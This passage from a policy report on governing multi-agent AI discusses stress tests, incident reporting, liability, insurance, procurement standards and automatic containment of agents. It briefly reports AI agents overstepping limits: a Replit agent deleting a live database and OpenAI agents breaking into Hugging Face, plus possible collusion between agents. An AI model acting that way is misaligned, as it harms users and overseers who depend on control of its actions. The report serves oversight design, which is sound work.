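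The supervisor can also test the market before anything goes wrong. A parliamentary committee has recommended AI-specific stress tests for the UK financial system by the end of 2026. Such a test would need at least two rounds to catch the price loop. In the first, the supervisor would ask what customers' agents would do if one insurer cut its price by $10, and would learn that all 60,000 would move to that insurer. In the second, it would give the insurers that result and record their new prices. If the supervisor stopped after the first round, it would see an influx of customers at one insurer but miss the rising prices.

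### Reporting incidents and near misses

Supervisors can combine only the information that companies report to them. Public databases already collect reports of AI failures that reach the news or social media. For instance, a customer of the coding company Replit posted on X that Replit's agent had deleted a live database. But Reid and colleagues point out that nobody yet collects reports of the subtler failures that companies discover internally.

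Near misses may be the most useful of these, because a company can learn from them before anyone is harmed. OpenAI's security alert of 27 June was a near miss that came two weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face. If other developers had reported similar message boards, the staff on call might have understood the alert's importance.

Financial firms have pooled anonymous reports of fraud, system failures and other operational losses since 2002 through ORX, an association they own, according to an opinion article in Observer by an adviser to companies. The firms use common definitions, and the banking database holds more than one million events. The article argues that AI likewise needs a shared definition of an incident and a shared record of incidents.

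The banks' model would need one change to work for emergent harms, a way to link reports about the same deal. If the insurer reports an overpayment and a repair shop reports an unusual order from the same deal, nobody can match the two reports once the database has removed the names and transaction numbers. A trusted operator could keep the transaction numbers in a separate file and use them only to link reports.

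Companies also need a reason to report, since a report can become evidence against them. US aviation deals with this by separating the people who learn from mistakes from those who punish them. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. A similar scheme for AI agents could protect the report while leaving victims free to sue on other evidence. Reports of serious harm would still have to be compulsory, because a company facing a large claim would have little reason to volunteer one.

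AI Frontiers proposes another source of information, "model deployment cards", which would describe how agents behave after release. Supervisors could use them to see which problems recur across many companies. If developers write their own cards, someone independent would have to check them.

### Limiting dependence on one model

A platform or regulator could limit the share of agents that run on any one model. In the earlier fleet, a shared trigger stopped all 1,000 agents on 1% of days. If the agents were split equally among four models that failed independently at the same rate, some agents would stop on about 4% of days, but usually only 250 of them. The average would still be ten stopped agents a day.

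A limit therefore replaces rare, large failures with smaller, more frequent ones. This is worthwhile if the marketplace has enough people to cover for 250 agents but not 1,000. It may not be if every interruption is expensive regardless of size, or if the second, third and fourth models are much less reliable than the first.

Models sold under four brand names also aren't necessarily independent. Reed and colleagues warn that agents trained on overlapping data may settle on similar strategies without any contact. They overstate the contrast with people when they write that correlated human behaviour is always intentional, since depositors can start a bank run without planning one. But their warning means a regulator would have to measure how often models fail together instead of counting suppliers.

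A lighter rule would require important services to show that they can move to another model within a day. This would shorten a shared failure, though it wouldn't prevent one. When Anthropic had to switch off two models for 18 days in June 2026, a business with a tested replacement could have been working again long before the models were back online.

### Dividing the bill

Victims of an emergent harm may need compensation long before anyone can explain how it happened. Courts can already make several wrongdoers share liability, but Srinivasan (2026) explains that courts would need a record of the instructions and data that passed between agents at each handover. Most multi-agent systems don't keep such a record, and a company may not even know which other agents its own agent called on.

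*Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, describes a workshop where participants favoured assigning responsibility in advance. One option is strict liability, under which a company pays for certain harms even without proof that it was careless. Each company in the chain would know which part it answers for and could set its safeguards and prices accordingly.

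Courts have sometimes divided liability without knowing who caused a particular injury. In 1980 the California Supreme Court let women harmed by the drug DES seek damages from its manufacturers in proportion to market share, because the women could not identify which company had made the pills their mothers took. The price loop is a harder case because each insurer's pricing rule was harmless until it interacted with the others, whereas every DES manufacturer had sold a harmful drug.

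Dividing liability equally can also leave companies with little reason to prevent the harm. Suppose 50 repair shops share liability for anything their agents do together. If one shop spent $10,000 on a safeguard that reduced the expected joint harm by $100,000, its one-fiftieth share of the savings would be only $2,000, so it would lose money. If the marketplace operator owed the whole amount, it would save the full $100,000. It could pay for the safeguard or require it, and recover the cost through its fees. Liability for emergent harm therefore works best when it falls on someone who can change the whole network, though the threat of a large claim may discourage small operators from opening a marketplace.

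*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) sets out three approaches for the United States. The "stick" is ordinary liability. The "carrot" gives companies immunity from lawsuits if they take precautions such as getting outside audits and publishing information. The "net" is a fund that compensates victims quickly without deciding who was at fault.

The fund suits emergent harms best, because a customer overcharged in the price loop would need to prove only the loss. But it would weaken deterrence if every company paid the same fee regardless of what its agents did, so the operator could charge more for agents that can spend money or act without approval. Immunity would be risky at this stage because, if the required audit examined each agent alone, fifty shops could pass it, cause harm together and leave the victims with nobody to sue.

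### How a buyer or insurer can make AIUC-1 binding

AIUC-1 is a voluntary standard for AI agents that combines technical requirements with independent audits. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. According to Observer, companies including JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft contributed to it, and insurers are starting to write policies against it.

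No law requires a supplier to follow AIUC-1, but a contract can, and failing to meet the standard is then a breach of contract. When the car insurer buys a claims agent, it could require the supplier to hold a current certificate, provide independent test results for this kind of work, hand over evidence after an incident and correct any control that fails. The contract would also let the insurer suspend the agent until the supplier has fixed the problem.

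An insurer can also press a supplier to get certified by refusing to cover it without a certificate, or by charging it more. Cyber insurers did this with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. They made it a condition of cover, and companies installed it to stay insured. If the largest buyers and their insurers all ask for the same standard, a supplier that ignores it will struggle to find customers.

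The *Observer* article urges big banks, health systems and retailers to agree on minimum terms and put them in their next AI contracts. Smaller companies would also benefit, because suppliers would build to the large buyers' terms. In the summer of 2026, a group called PACT AI began to bring companies, insurers and others together around independent verification. Its members include the US National Retail Federation and Mount Sinai Health System. Competition law limits how far rivals can agree on such terms, but a public hospital or government department can set its own when it buys agents, and large public buyers could have considerable influence.

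These methods are limited by the standard behind them. The logs that AIUC-1 requires would help to reconstruct a bad repair deal, but certifying one supplier's agents does not test how they behave in a group. Buyers could partly address this with a contract clause requiring suppliers to join a yearly group test and record shared transaction numbers.

Liability insurance pays only what the policyholder legally owes. In the price loop nobody owes anything, so an insurer would have no reason to ask about it. Lawmakers would have to assign liability for emergent harm before insurers had a financial interest in preventing it.

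Even then, insurers would have little evidence for setting a price. As with the 300 clean simulations, 300 policy-years without a claim would rule out only claim rates above about 1% a year, so the expected cost of $1 million in cover could be anywhere from almost nothing to $10,000 a year. An insurer might charge too much and lose customers, or charge too little and encourage reckless use. Shared incident records would narrow the range.

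Even with more records, insurers would still face the risk that customers who depend on one model all claim together. An insurance company with 1,000 policies, each with a 1% annual chance of a $100,000 claim, expects to pay about $1 million a year, but a shared failure would cost it $100 million at once. Private insurers would probably exclude or cap such events. Many did so for terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, and in 2002 the US government agreed to share the largest losses. A similar guarantee for AI would keep insurance available, but taxpayers would carry a risk that companies created by relying on the same model.

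### The Cooperative AI Foundation's five actions

In September 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation published the memo *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*. It grew out of a workshop the foundation held in Paris with the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. According to the foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), 40 experts in governance, policy, ethics, law and technical research took part.

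The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* (2026) summarises five actions. The right-hand column lists suggestions for who could begin each one, based on the powers that companies and public bodies already have.

| Action | What the memo proposes | Who could begin |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Standard agent IDs, registries of models, and infrastructure for tracing responsibility | Protocol maintainers and marketplace operators |
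| Evaluate | Tests and closed environments that reveal conflict, collusion and hostile influence between agents | Marketplace operators, with developers and independent testers |
| Monitor | Continuous monitoring, and automatic containment that works as fast as the agents | Marketplaces, payment networks and cloud companies |
| Report | Ways to identify and report incidents before they spread into larger failures | Regulators, or an association like ORX |
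| Incentivise | Liability rules, insurance and procurement standards that reward responsible behaviour | Lawmakers, insurers and large buyers |

The five actions depend on one another. Without IDs, two companies' reports of the same event are hard to match, and without reports an insurer can't set a sensible price. Large buyers can act before the other measures are in place by demanding evidence from their suppliers in the next contract. The memo also discusses possible lessons from financial markets, self-driving vehicles and legal systems. Its proposals rest on expert discussion, so they have weaker support than the trading pauses, which markets have used for years.

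Automatic containment needs the most care. Halting every agent in a hospital supply network because of a false alarm could do more damage than the fault the halt was meant to contain. The operator could first slow new orders, then stop only the affected type of agent, while keeping a way for people to handle urgent work.

### Cost, power and agents beyond the law

A complete record of what agents do would be expensive. In 2016 the SEC estimated that its audit trail would cost the industry about $1.7 billion a year, and that market had only a few exchanges and a well-defined product. A supervisor of agents could start by requiring only companies that run many agents to report large payments and incidents, and extend the requirement only where the reports proved useful.

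The same record would worsen the privacy problems of agent IDs, since its owner could follow every agent's dealings. The audit trail raised similar fears, and in February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report the names, addresses and birth years of individual customers. Investigators can still find out from the broker which customer placed a suspicious order, but this takes an extra step.

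A power to stop agents is also easy to misuse. A government could halt a critic's agents along with faulty ones, and a dominant platform could suspend a competitor's and call it a precaution. The pauses in share trading limit this danger because their trigger is published and their duration is short and fixed. Hidden triggers, which Reid and colleagues prefer for shared resources, make a limit harder to game but also make abuse harder to detect. An independent reviewer could hold the hidden trigger and check each use of it afterwards.

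The hardest cases involve agents whose owners are anonymous or live where no regulator will act. According to Biometric Update, developers can't recall a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, once those weights are out of their control. Anyone with a copy can then run agents without an ID or insurance, and without reporting incidents.

Many of these agents still need something from companies within reach of the law, such as a bank transfer, a rented server or a delivery. An Australian regulator can require Australian banks to delay large payments from agents that nobody has vouched for, even if it can't inspect an anonymous owner abroad. The rule would work better against fraud and market manipulation than against sabotage. The agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need to buy anything from it, so a limit on payments would not have stopped them.
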